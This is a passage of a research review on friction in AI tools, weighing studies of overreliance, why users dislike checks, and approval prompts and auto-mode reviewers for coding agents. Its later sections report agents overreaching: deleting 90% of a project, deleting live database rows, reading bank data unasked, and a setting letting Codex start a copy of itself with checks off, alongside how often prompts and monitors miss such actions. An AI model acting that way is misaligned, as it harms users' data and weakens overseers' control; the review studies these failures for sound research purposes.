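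If people's memory of their own text is a rough guide to how much thought they put into it, the results give the claim some support. Drafting an answer first was the least frustrating design and the only one that did not significantly improve recall. But the largest gain in recall came from the chatbot that replied only with questions, which was not the most frustrating design. With a chatbot limited to one sentence per reply, which was also not the most frustrating, people were significantly better than with the ordinary chatbot at telling a sentence they had written from three decoys.

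People's reasons for being frustrated suggest that they objected to effort that seemed wasted. One participant complained that the 20-word rule made them "supply 100 words to get back 50 words." Others disliked the 15-second limit because the text vanished before they had finished reading it, and they had to reveal it again. Neither complaint was about having to think, but a questionnaire that measures only frustration would not distinguish a clumsy restriction from a demanding but useful one.

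*Drag or Traction* went further and made the AI's output deliberately awkward. Six designers had seven minutes for each of four brainstorming tasks. The output was ordinary in the first task, had every second word hidden in the second, appeared one word at a time in the third, and consisted of cryptic metaphors in the fourth.

Two of the six resisted. The designer who had pasted the AI's ordinary output word for word rejected all three kinds of friction, saying, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." Another gave up at the metaphors, though these always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Of the others, one treated the metaphors as a "mini-game," and another used the slow text as time to come up with her own ideas. A third hardly noticed the missing words because she already skimmed AI text for keywords.

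From this, *Drag or Traction* concludes that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. That would be a serious problem for anyone designing safeguards, but the direct evidence is one designer who both copied the AI's text and rejected the friction. The paper also contrasts the mixed reactions it reports with what it calls the "uniform finding" of the 2021 experiment. This contrast is misleading because the 2021 ratings were averages, and an average can drop slightly even when some people loved a design and others hated it.

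Brainstorming has no planted errors to catch, and the designers risked little by using a poor idea. A person who refuses to interpret a metaphor during a seven-minute exercise may still be willing to answer a question before sending a report to a client.

### The results side by side

| Study | Added step | Effect on errors | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Wait, decide first or ask for advice | People accepted 48% of the AI's wrong carbohydrate sources, down from 64% with explanations | Liking and trust slightly lower, not significantly; complexity significantly higher |
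| Ghosh and colleagues | Assumptions question, what-if question or both | Less overreliance with assumptions than with what-if; no significant difference from no question | No significant difference in workload; both questions together rated most helpful |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Decide first | No overall benefit; possibly more overreliance when the AI was always wrong | No significant difference in trust |
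| Kokje and colleagues, first experiment | Ask for advice | No significant overall difference; slightly worse when the AI was right | Not a main outcome |
| *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* | Write a response first | Did not offset the AI's false statements | Users found it too much effort |
| *AI Watchdog* | Warning, with or without a compulsory reply | People followed 54% of manipulative advice with a dismissable warning, 63% with a compulsory reply and 72% with neither | Liking not an outcome; general trust in AI similar |
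| Chen and Gero | Six restrictions on a chatbot | Not measured; five of the six improved recall | Workload, frustration and sense of ownership all higher |
| *Drag or Traction* | Fragmented, slow or cryptic output | Not measured | Two of six designers resisted; others found uses for it |

### Which version of the claim survives?

None of the later experiments in the table found a design that clearly reduced errors compared with ordinary use and that people also liked significantly less. So none clearly confirms the strong version of the claim, that the most protective designs are the least popular. Ghosh and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, and their raw results lean the other way.

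The strong version of the claim holds only if more effort makes a design both less pleasant and more protective. There is reasonable evidence that effort makes a design less pleasant, although the questions about AI plans did not noticeably raise workload. The evidence that effort makes a design more protective is much weaker. Requiring users to type a reply to a warning worked no better than letting them dismiss it, and asking two questions about a plan did not clearly work better than asking one. If extra effort does not reliably add protection, there is no reason to expect the least popular design to be the safest.

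A more modest version of the claim has held up. Friction often takes time and effort, and some people dislike it enough to refuse it or work around it, which matters to anyone who has to get a safeguard adopted. But complaints and bad ratings do not show that a safeguard works or makes users think, because people rate steps that waste their time just as badly.

These studies do not rule out a moderate trade-off. Most had between 24 and 60 people in each group or in total, and several were designed to test something else. A proper test would have the same people use several kinds of friction on work with planted errors, rate each kind, and then choose which to keep for further work. The interviews about AI plans came closest, but they involved only 12 people, and each person saw the same planted error under every design.

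The tools in these experiments are also dated. The studies of AI plans, chatbot restrictions, manipulative advice and awkward output all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Researchers can measure overreliance on a model of any quality by planting errors, but people's patience with a check probably depends on how often it finds an error. As models make fewer mistakes, the same question or delay will more often interrupt correct work, and people may dislike it more even if it still catches the same share of the remaining errors.

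## Why do people dislike steps that help them?

People might dislike a helpful step because thinking is unpleasant, or because they can't see what the step has done for them. The difference matters to designers because a better question might satisfy someone who objected to a pointless one, but it will not win over someone who hates having to think.

### Thinking takes effort

The simplest explanation is that mental effort feels bad. Psychologists have long assumed that people choose the easier of two ways to get the same reward, but most experiments recorded people's choices, not their feelings. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) therefore pooled 170 studies in which 4,670 people had filled in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. Tasks that took more effort were also more frustrating, and the correlation was strong. It held for people with and without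 a university education, and for tasks with and without feedback. Of 15 characteristics of people and tasks, only region made a significant difference, with effort feeling somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, dispute the conclusion that effort is unpleasant in itself. They argue that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone is thinking. A hard task may frustrate people because they are doing badly at it, which would link high effort ratings to unpleasant feelings even if they enjoyed the thinking. It is also unclear whether the studies included any thinking that people had chosen to do, which theories of intrinsic motivation predict will feel good.

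Both sides would expect friction to annoy people, since users rarely choose it, but they disagree about whether the annoyance is inevitable. Otto and colleagues (2026) review the competing theories of why effort feels unpleasant and note that psychologists have not settled the question.

Effort and discomfort can also move in opposite directions. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) gave 401 people a demanding memory task. As it went on, people reported less effort but more discomfort. How they later remembered the discomfort depended mostly on its worst and last moments. If the same is true of work with AI, a check at the end of a job could make people remember the whole job as more unpleasant than the same check halfway through would.

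Chen and Gero's participants found drafting their own answer the least frustrating of the six restrictions, although a draft takes more thought than sliding a timer to reveal some text. Dislike of effort does not explain this result, and it also leaves out what people get from effort. Bijleveld, one of the researchers behind the pooled analysis, suggests in an article from Radboud University that AI will spare people some unpleasant thinking but make the results less rewarding. Chen and Gero's ratings fit this. Participants rated their sense that the writing was their own at an average of 2.00 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot, 4.25 with the chatbot that only asked questions, and 4.71 when they wrote without AI.

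### Effort that seems pointless

People may mind effort less when they can see the point of it. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, offer some evidence for this from 85 students and recent graduates, whom they divided among four chatbots:

- The standard chatbot gave a full answer straight away.
- The explain-back version asked users to put its answer into their own words, then corrected any misunderstanding.
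- The contrastive version raised counterarguments and plausible wrong answers, with quiz questions about them.
- The guided-hints version held back the solution and nudged users towards the next step.

Participants had six to eight minutes to understand an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins.

The contrastive version had the highest average rating for mental demand, 4.85, and the lowest for frustration, 2.00. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that people can work hard without getting frustrated if the struggle feels purposeful. Complaints about other tools are consistent with this. One of Chen and Gero's participants objected to the 20-word minimum because it meant writing "things for the sake of writing things."

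The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The paper reports no significance test for the differences in mental demand or frustration, and overall workload did not differ significantly among the four groups. Users of the contrastive version could ignore its questions, and they answered only about 0.8 quizzes per task after seeing about 2.5. They may have stayed calm because they could skip questions they found tiresome. It is also unclear whether the questions helped. The paper's discussion describes the group's improvement over the standard chatbot as significant, but the statistical test on the puzzle did not reach significance (p = 0.08).

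Eleftheriou and colleagues also report that people who interacted more with the guided-hints version were less frustrated. The correlation was -0.32 in a group of only about 21 people, so it could easily be due to chance. A better test of purposeful effort would give everyone the same required question and tell only some of them what it was for.

### Ease feels like understanding

People judge how well they understand something partly by how easily they took it in. A fluent answer from an AI can leave users feeling that they understand the subject, so a step that makes them go over it again seems redundant.

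On the concept task, the standard chatbot group rated its understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded its written answers. The explain-back group rated its understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On the puzzle, the standard group scored 1.40 out of 4. Guided hints raised puzzle scores the most, by more than a standard deviation.

That was the only significant improvement over the standard chatbot on either task. The explain-back group's higher score on the concept task could be due to chance, so the contrast between confidence and competence is suggestive at best. Eleftheriou and colleagues make the contrast look starker by setting a rating of 4.65 from the concept task beside a score of 1.40 from the puzzle.

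The chatbots also differed in ways other than friction. The standard one gave longer answers, and only the other three offered summaries and quizzes. People may have done better with guided hints partly because they had less to read.

Ratings of trust and user experience did not differ significantly among the groups, so any overconfidence that fluent answers caused did not visibly turn people against friction.

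The evidence from classrooms is older and stronger, and research like it led Buçinca and colleagues to expect a trade-off in AI tools. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) taught 149 Harvard physics students one class by lecture and another by active learning. In the active class, students attempted each problem in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. In the lecture, they listened and filled in the answers as the instructor solved the problems. Both methods used the same handouts, slides and solutions, and a second group had the two methods in the opposite order.

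Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the active class than after the lecture, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the class into the top third. But they felt they had learned less, by 0.56 standard deviations. Of the 17 students interviewed, 16 enjoyed the lecture more, 15 found the active class disjointed, 14 described frustration and confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

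Deslauriers and colleagues think students took their struggle as a sign that they were learning badly. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and in that analysis the type of class made no significant difference. The researchers treat this rating as a measure of how smoothly the instructor taught. But "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are nearly the same opinion, so the correlation isn't surprising.

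If students misread effort, explaining the mistake to them might help. The researchers tried this in a semester-long course that began with a 20-minute talk on why active learning works and why it can feel as if it doesn't. Afterwards, 75% of students said the talk had made them more favorable to active learning, but the researchers had no comparison group that went without the talk.

Students sometimes do feel that they learn more when the work is harder. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment similar to the Harvard one, with 146 medical students. They too learned more in the active session, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their feeling of learning was also higher, by 0.56 standard deviations. The Harvard effect on feeling of learning was the same size in the opposite direction. The effort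 may have felt less like failure to the medical students because they had worked in teams during their first year, and because they discussed each question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, which gave them less time to get stuck.

The comparison with AI tools is also limited because a worker who checks a correct draft usually leaves it unchanged, whereas students who struggle with a physics problem learn from it even if they solve it correctly the first time. The students at Harvard were wrong about what they had gained, but the worker may be right to feel that the check achieved nothing on that occasion.

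### Prevented errors stay out of sight

A step takes the user time or effort every time, but it helps only when the AI is wrong. Even then, often nobody notices the benefit, as happened with the warnings in *AI Watchdog*.

People who skip a check may never find out what they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a hidden error that they missed. The researchers warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

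Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the error. Someone who missed it finished sooner and felt almost as sure of the result, so they had no reason to want another check.

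Much of the checking people did was also useless. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those they did only something general, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to look over its work. In one task, a program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. People produced evidence of the error in 35 tasks but failed to recognize it in five of them. Someone whose checks are too general to find anything could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

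Seeing the AI fail may make checking feel worthwhile for a short time, but the evidence is limited. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one with a visible error, people fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and overall, participants were no better at catching hidden errors after a visible failure than before one.

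Halfway through, participants got feedback on how their first three solutions had turned out. They then fixed 51% of hidden errors, up from 28%, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Hidden benefits cannot explain why people dislike a step the first time they use it, before they could know how often it catches a problem. Chen and Gero's participants used each of six restrictions for a single paragraph, and all six frustrated them.

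### Interrupted work

A step can also annoy people by breaking their concentration. Two of Chen and Gero's designs repeatedly hid the chatbot's reply, one after 15 seconds and the other whenever the user let go of four keys. One participant spent the time working out "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing an argument. Another could not scroll properly because holding the keys took both hands. Some people put their effort into keeping hold of the text, asking for a few bullet points or one sentence at a time so that they could take in the reply before it disappeared.

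Interruptions were also among the main complaints about active teaching. Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 students, and 14 objected to the breaks when the class moved from group work to the instructor's feedback.

AI agents may make the problem worse because people often do something else while the agent works. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who scrolled through YouTube while it worked. A request for approval would interrupt that activity as well as the task, and the user would have to remember what the agent was doing before judging the request.

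But some interruptions bother people very little. In one of Chen and Gero's six designs, participants had to draft their own answer after sending a prompt and before getting a reply, yet this was the least frustrating design. The pause came before there was any reply to lose, and the draft was still useful afterwards. One participant wrote down what they already knew about space exploration, then asked the chatbot to generate more ideas and combine them with the draft. The timing of a step, and whether people can use what they produce during it, may therefore matter more than the interruption itself, but the six designs differed in too many other ways to show this clearly.

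### Being made to do it

People may resent a step simply because they have no choice. *Drag or Traction* cites psychological reactance, the theory that people push back when they feel something threatens their freedom. This could explain why someone would pad a prompt with meaningless letters to get past a word minimum, but a person who just wanted to save time might do the same.

The contrastive chatbot gives some indirect support, since its users could skip the questions and reported little frustration. The other evidence is mixed. Deslauriers and colleagues cite earlier reports from instructors that students dislike being forced to work together, but none of the 17 students they interviewed raised group work as a problem. The instructors may have mistaken complaints about confusion and interruptions for resentment at being told what to do.

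People can be annoyed by a restriction and still feel more in charge of the result than they would with a chatbot that writes everything. Before Chen and Gero's experiment, participants tended to agree that they lacked control over their writing when they used AI. The experiment's restrictions made the writing feel more like their own.

People also react very differently to the same imposed step. *Drag or Traction* attributes its designers' mixed reactions to "Friction Disposition." Because the study had only six participants, the term describes their differences more than it explains them. Similarly, knowing that someone has a high or low Need for Cognition is not enough to explain why they object to a particular step.

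None of these studies tested resentment directly. Researchers could do so by letting some people choose a step, imposing the same step on others, and comparing the two groups' reactions.

### Deadlines and the decision to check

Someone with a deadline may resent a step they would accept on another day. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight students and four professionals, about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The users said that how closely they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." Another worried about falling behind colleagues and competitors who use AI, which suggests that people can feel rushed even without a formal deadline.

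Users also checked less after the AI had done well. One interviewee looked closely at its work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. A step that seemed sensible early on may therefore seem unnecessary later, even if the risk has not changed.

Professional developers make similar compromises. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some found the agent's code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Relying on tests saves time but would have missed every hidden error in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. One participant in that experiment made this mistake: "when both passed, I assumed the solution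 was correct."

The developers did, however, choose to do some extra work. They set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it and watched it run. People who choose such steps evidently do not object to oversight itself, though they may still object to a step that somebody else has put in the wrong place.

People skip checks even when they have no deadline, so deadlines cannot be the whole explanation. In the programming experiment, participants moved on once the automatic checks passed and they were satisfied with their solution, but they left most of the hidden errors unfixed. One participant said the stakes felt too low to justify more effort.

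The interviews also show that people sometimes stop checking without deciding to. Some knew they were doing it. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, and another deliberately paid less attention to work that did not seem to need it. But someone else said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Several noticed only when something went wrong, such as the AI citing an article that did not exist. People cannot recall lapses they never noticed, so the interviews probably understate how often people stop checking without realizing it.

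People can stay busy working with an AI and not notice that they have stopped overseeing it. Interviewees described long exchanges in which they approved commands or told the AI to fix whatever had failed, without thinking about what it was doing. This can feel like supervision, so a separate check may seem like a repeat of work they have already done.

People have some sense of how hard they have checked. In the programming experiment, 16 people caught one hidden error and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the error. Participants were much worse at judging whether they had checked enough. Beginners caught 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers caught 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

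## What happens to approval prompts when people use AI agents every day?

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours. Approval prompts provide evidence from ordinary work, because programmers who use AI agents answer them every day and the companies that sell the agents can count the answers.

### How an agent asks for permission

A coding agent is an AI model connected to a program that can read files, change them and run commands on the user's computer. The user describes a job, and the model chooses a first action. The program carries it out and passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, note that one session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. (YOLO mode, from "you only live once", is programmers' slang for running an agent with its prompts switched off.)

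An AI agent may ask the user to approve any action before taking it. Products differ in which actions need approval. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before changing a file or running a command. OpenAI's Codex can edit files in the project folder without asking, but needs approval to go outside its sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. The user can then approve only that action or, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, all actions of that type for the rest of the session.

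AI agents ask for approval even on simple tasks. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 112 small file tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, and chose "don't ask again" whenever an agent offered it. Codex still asked 0.4 times per task on average, Claude Code 0.9, Copilot 1.3 and Gemini 2.2. A job with hundreds of such steps can therefore produce dozens or hundreds of prompts.

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts but does not eliminate them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. At that rate, a job of 500 actions would bring 36 prompts. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland)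 reports that at Cursor, which makes another coding tool, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

The prompts can also be hard to understand. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a short program that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the new word. The "don't ask again" option would have approved all later edits made with the same editing command, in any file. A short, routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" can be just as obscure, because it runs whatever code is in setup.py and the prompt does not show that code.

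### Approving, allowing and switching off

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them, but only 3% of permission prompts.

A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to get it revised, so the gap does not measure how carefully people read each kind of request. But it does show that Claude Code's users do not automatically approve every request.

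The settings data are better evidence that users reject prompts in practice. In June 2026, 49.5% of the active users who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off altogether.

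Some standing rules are harmless, such as one that lets the agent run a tool for tidying code. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command, and that another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much. For example, a rule allowing any command that starts with "python" lets the agent write and run a program to do almost anything. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to all active users or only to those who wrote rules. If they refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection. If they refer only to those who wrote rules, about a quarter of active users did.

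Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is weaker evidence that users object to approval prompts, because it includes anyone who ever clicked the button for a harmless command.

People at OpenAI behave similarly. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of the company's own users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person's settings let Codex start another copy of itself with checks switched off.

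People hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an early 2026 Anthropic study, reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an unofficial summary of the same study, puts the figure at over 40% for people who had used Claude Code about 750 times. But the rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

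Experienced users may be letting agents act without prior approval and stepping in when they see something go wrong. That can work well for code, which they can usually change back, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in a second. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed about it from the start.

### Do people read what they approve?

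Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. In another engineering post, it says that the more prompts people approve, the less attention they pay to each one. Both claims may be true, but an approval rate cannot establish either.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, including 30 for things the user would not want. A user who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but will probably stop only about one of the bad ones.

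Approval rates can be high even when a reviewer examines every request. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a separate AI agent, approved 713 of the 720 actions that went outside the sandbox, or 99%. Claude Code's users approved a slightly smaller share. The rise in their approval rate from 93% to 97% doesn't prove that they became less careful, because the agent may have been making fewer bad requests.

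Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

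Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also tested the commands on auto mode, a feature that uses an AI model to decide whether an action should go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

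Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in a session testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

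### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was testing its own product, chose the dangerous commands itself and published the result to support a change it was about to make. The testers also had nothing at risk. Someone whose own database was at risk would probably check a command to delete it more carefully, so the true rate in ordinary work could be well above 13.6%.

Other features of the experiment should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew somebody was evaluating them. The commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in real work may look reasonable.

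The 89% for auto mode is also likely too high for ordinary work. Anthropic's March account describes a test of an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what a user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

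Two independent experiments found that people refuse bad requests much more often. In the first, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the job required.

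Approving an extra action was sometimes reasonable. Most of these people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. They blocked 68% of the other extra actions.

In the second experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a limit set by the user. For example, the user might say that an auditor should get only summary totals, and the agent might then ask to send the auditor a file containing the full invoices. The 20 people who saw an ordinary prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55% of the requests that broke a limit.

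| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show what causes the gap. One likely reason is that people look harder when bad requests are common. Another is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and most people can judge a request to spend $25 on an airport lounge more easily than a line of code. A programmer's working day is closer to Anthropic's experiment, because many requests are technical and bad ones are rare.

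In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the ordinary approval prompt did not repeat the user's limit or show where the file had come from, so even a careful reader lacked the facts needed to spot the problem. A fuller prompt that included those facts cut unsafe approvals to 24%, but perceived workload rose from 27 to 43 out of 100.

Yan's results also suggest that showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them more careful. Another group saw only ten prompts because an AI model approved the other eight actions. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, yet people blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than the group that saw all 18 prompts. The session may have been too short to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help over a full working day.

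The time prompts take helps explain why people resist them. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the typical decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the fuller one. At those speeds, someone who gets 100 prompts a day would spend roughly 13, 27 or 55 minutes reviewing them, plus the time needed to get back to other work.

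### What developers say they do

People's own accounts of how they handle approval prompts are more favorable than the results of the experiment with planted commands. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. When asked how they handle requests, with more than one answer allowed, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

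Several interviewees described approval fatigue. One read the requests and approved them by hand but said, "This really is exhausting." Another paid close attention at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things and "stopped caring." A third sometimes turned the prompts off because clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

In the survey, 76.6% of developers also said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrative control of their computer. If developers do what they say, the prompts they approve without a careful look will mostly be harmless, and prompts will protect them better than the overall approval rate suggests.

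But people can act on such rules only if they notice that a request is unusual, and most of the paid testers did not. The two groups may also differ, because Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and people who agree to answer questions about permissions probably care more about them than most. Among these volunteers, 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to decide each time.

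In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the figure would include someone who approves requests to read files without close review but checks every deletion. However, reviewing the code afterwards does not replace reviewing the actions, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

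In the same survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than developers who were not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, so this does not show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that warning people about approval fatigue will prevent it.

### When approval fails to prevent damage

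Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Harm was confirmed in 158 reports, and the others described flaws or demonstrated ways of causing harm. Among cases where the reports showed whether the damage could be repaired, 40% involved permanent loss.

In 105 of the reports, the user's review contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. A few reports fall into both groups. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

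These reports cannot show how often damage occurs, because people post about lost files and not about sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also leave out cases in which somebody read a prompt and refused it in time. It is also impossible to know how many users who had switched prompts off would have refused the harmful action if prompted. The reports do show that some people lost work because they had switched prompts off, and that prompts left on can fail because they are uninformative.

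Anthropic tried to compare the damage agents did in real use under manual approval and under auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%.

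This evidence is weaker than it appears because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 sessions in each mode involved serious harm, and that all of them were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 160 sessions per 10,000 in manual mode but 400 per 10,000 in auto mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.5%, although the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose the mode themselves. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, manual mode would look more dangerous for that reason alone.

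The comparison confirms that serious harm can still occur under manual approval. Users either approved the harmful actions or had written rules that let the agent act without asking.

### Anthropic changes the default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. People who had set a different default kept it. Auto mode remained optional at first for large organizations and developers who pay by usage, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

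In the design that Anthropic described in March, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without any check, since users can usually undo the edits. An AI model reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, unless a narrow rule already allows them. When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

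The change removed most of the friction for most users, but Anthropic still recommends that they review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

Some users choose to check an agent's riskier actions by hand, even when no prompt forces them to. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally works in auto mode but leaves it when a session touches production systems, so that he can verify each action himself. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, said he did not want to "click approve all the time," but he returns to manual checks before the agent sends comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic picked these customers to promote the feature, so they are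 not typical, but they show that someone can dislike approving every action and still choose to check the most important ones.

A small survey in *Hedwig* (2026) is consistent with this. Of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others preferred check-ins only when something was risky or unexpected.

### Resistance without much protection

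Users turn approval prompts off and write rules to avoid them, even though they can easily answer one without thinking. This does not fit the idea that people resist a safeguard because it makes them think. The best available estimate, though flawed, is that people who see a dangerous request among routine ones usually approve it.

Users who resist prompts by switching them off weaken the protection further. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, prompts stop only about 10% overall. Standing rules would lower that figure again. Even if people were as careful with their own projects as Yan's participants were with the imaginary assistant, prompts would stop only 45% of dangerous commands.

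These numbers mean that a company cannot assume a prompt offers protection just because users find it a nuisance, or that a user reviewed an action just because they approved it. The numbers don't show whether an individual user is wrong to click through, which depends on how likely a bad request is and how much harm it could do.

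## When is it reasonable to skip a check?

It can be reasonable to skip a check when the effort it takes outweighs the harm it prevents. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied this test to computer security advice, such as rules for choosing passwords and spotting fraudulent websites. Herley argued that ignoring this advice was usually the rational choice, though many security specialists thought people ignored it because they were lazy or did not understand the danger.

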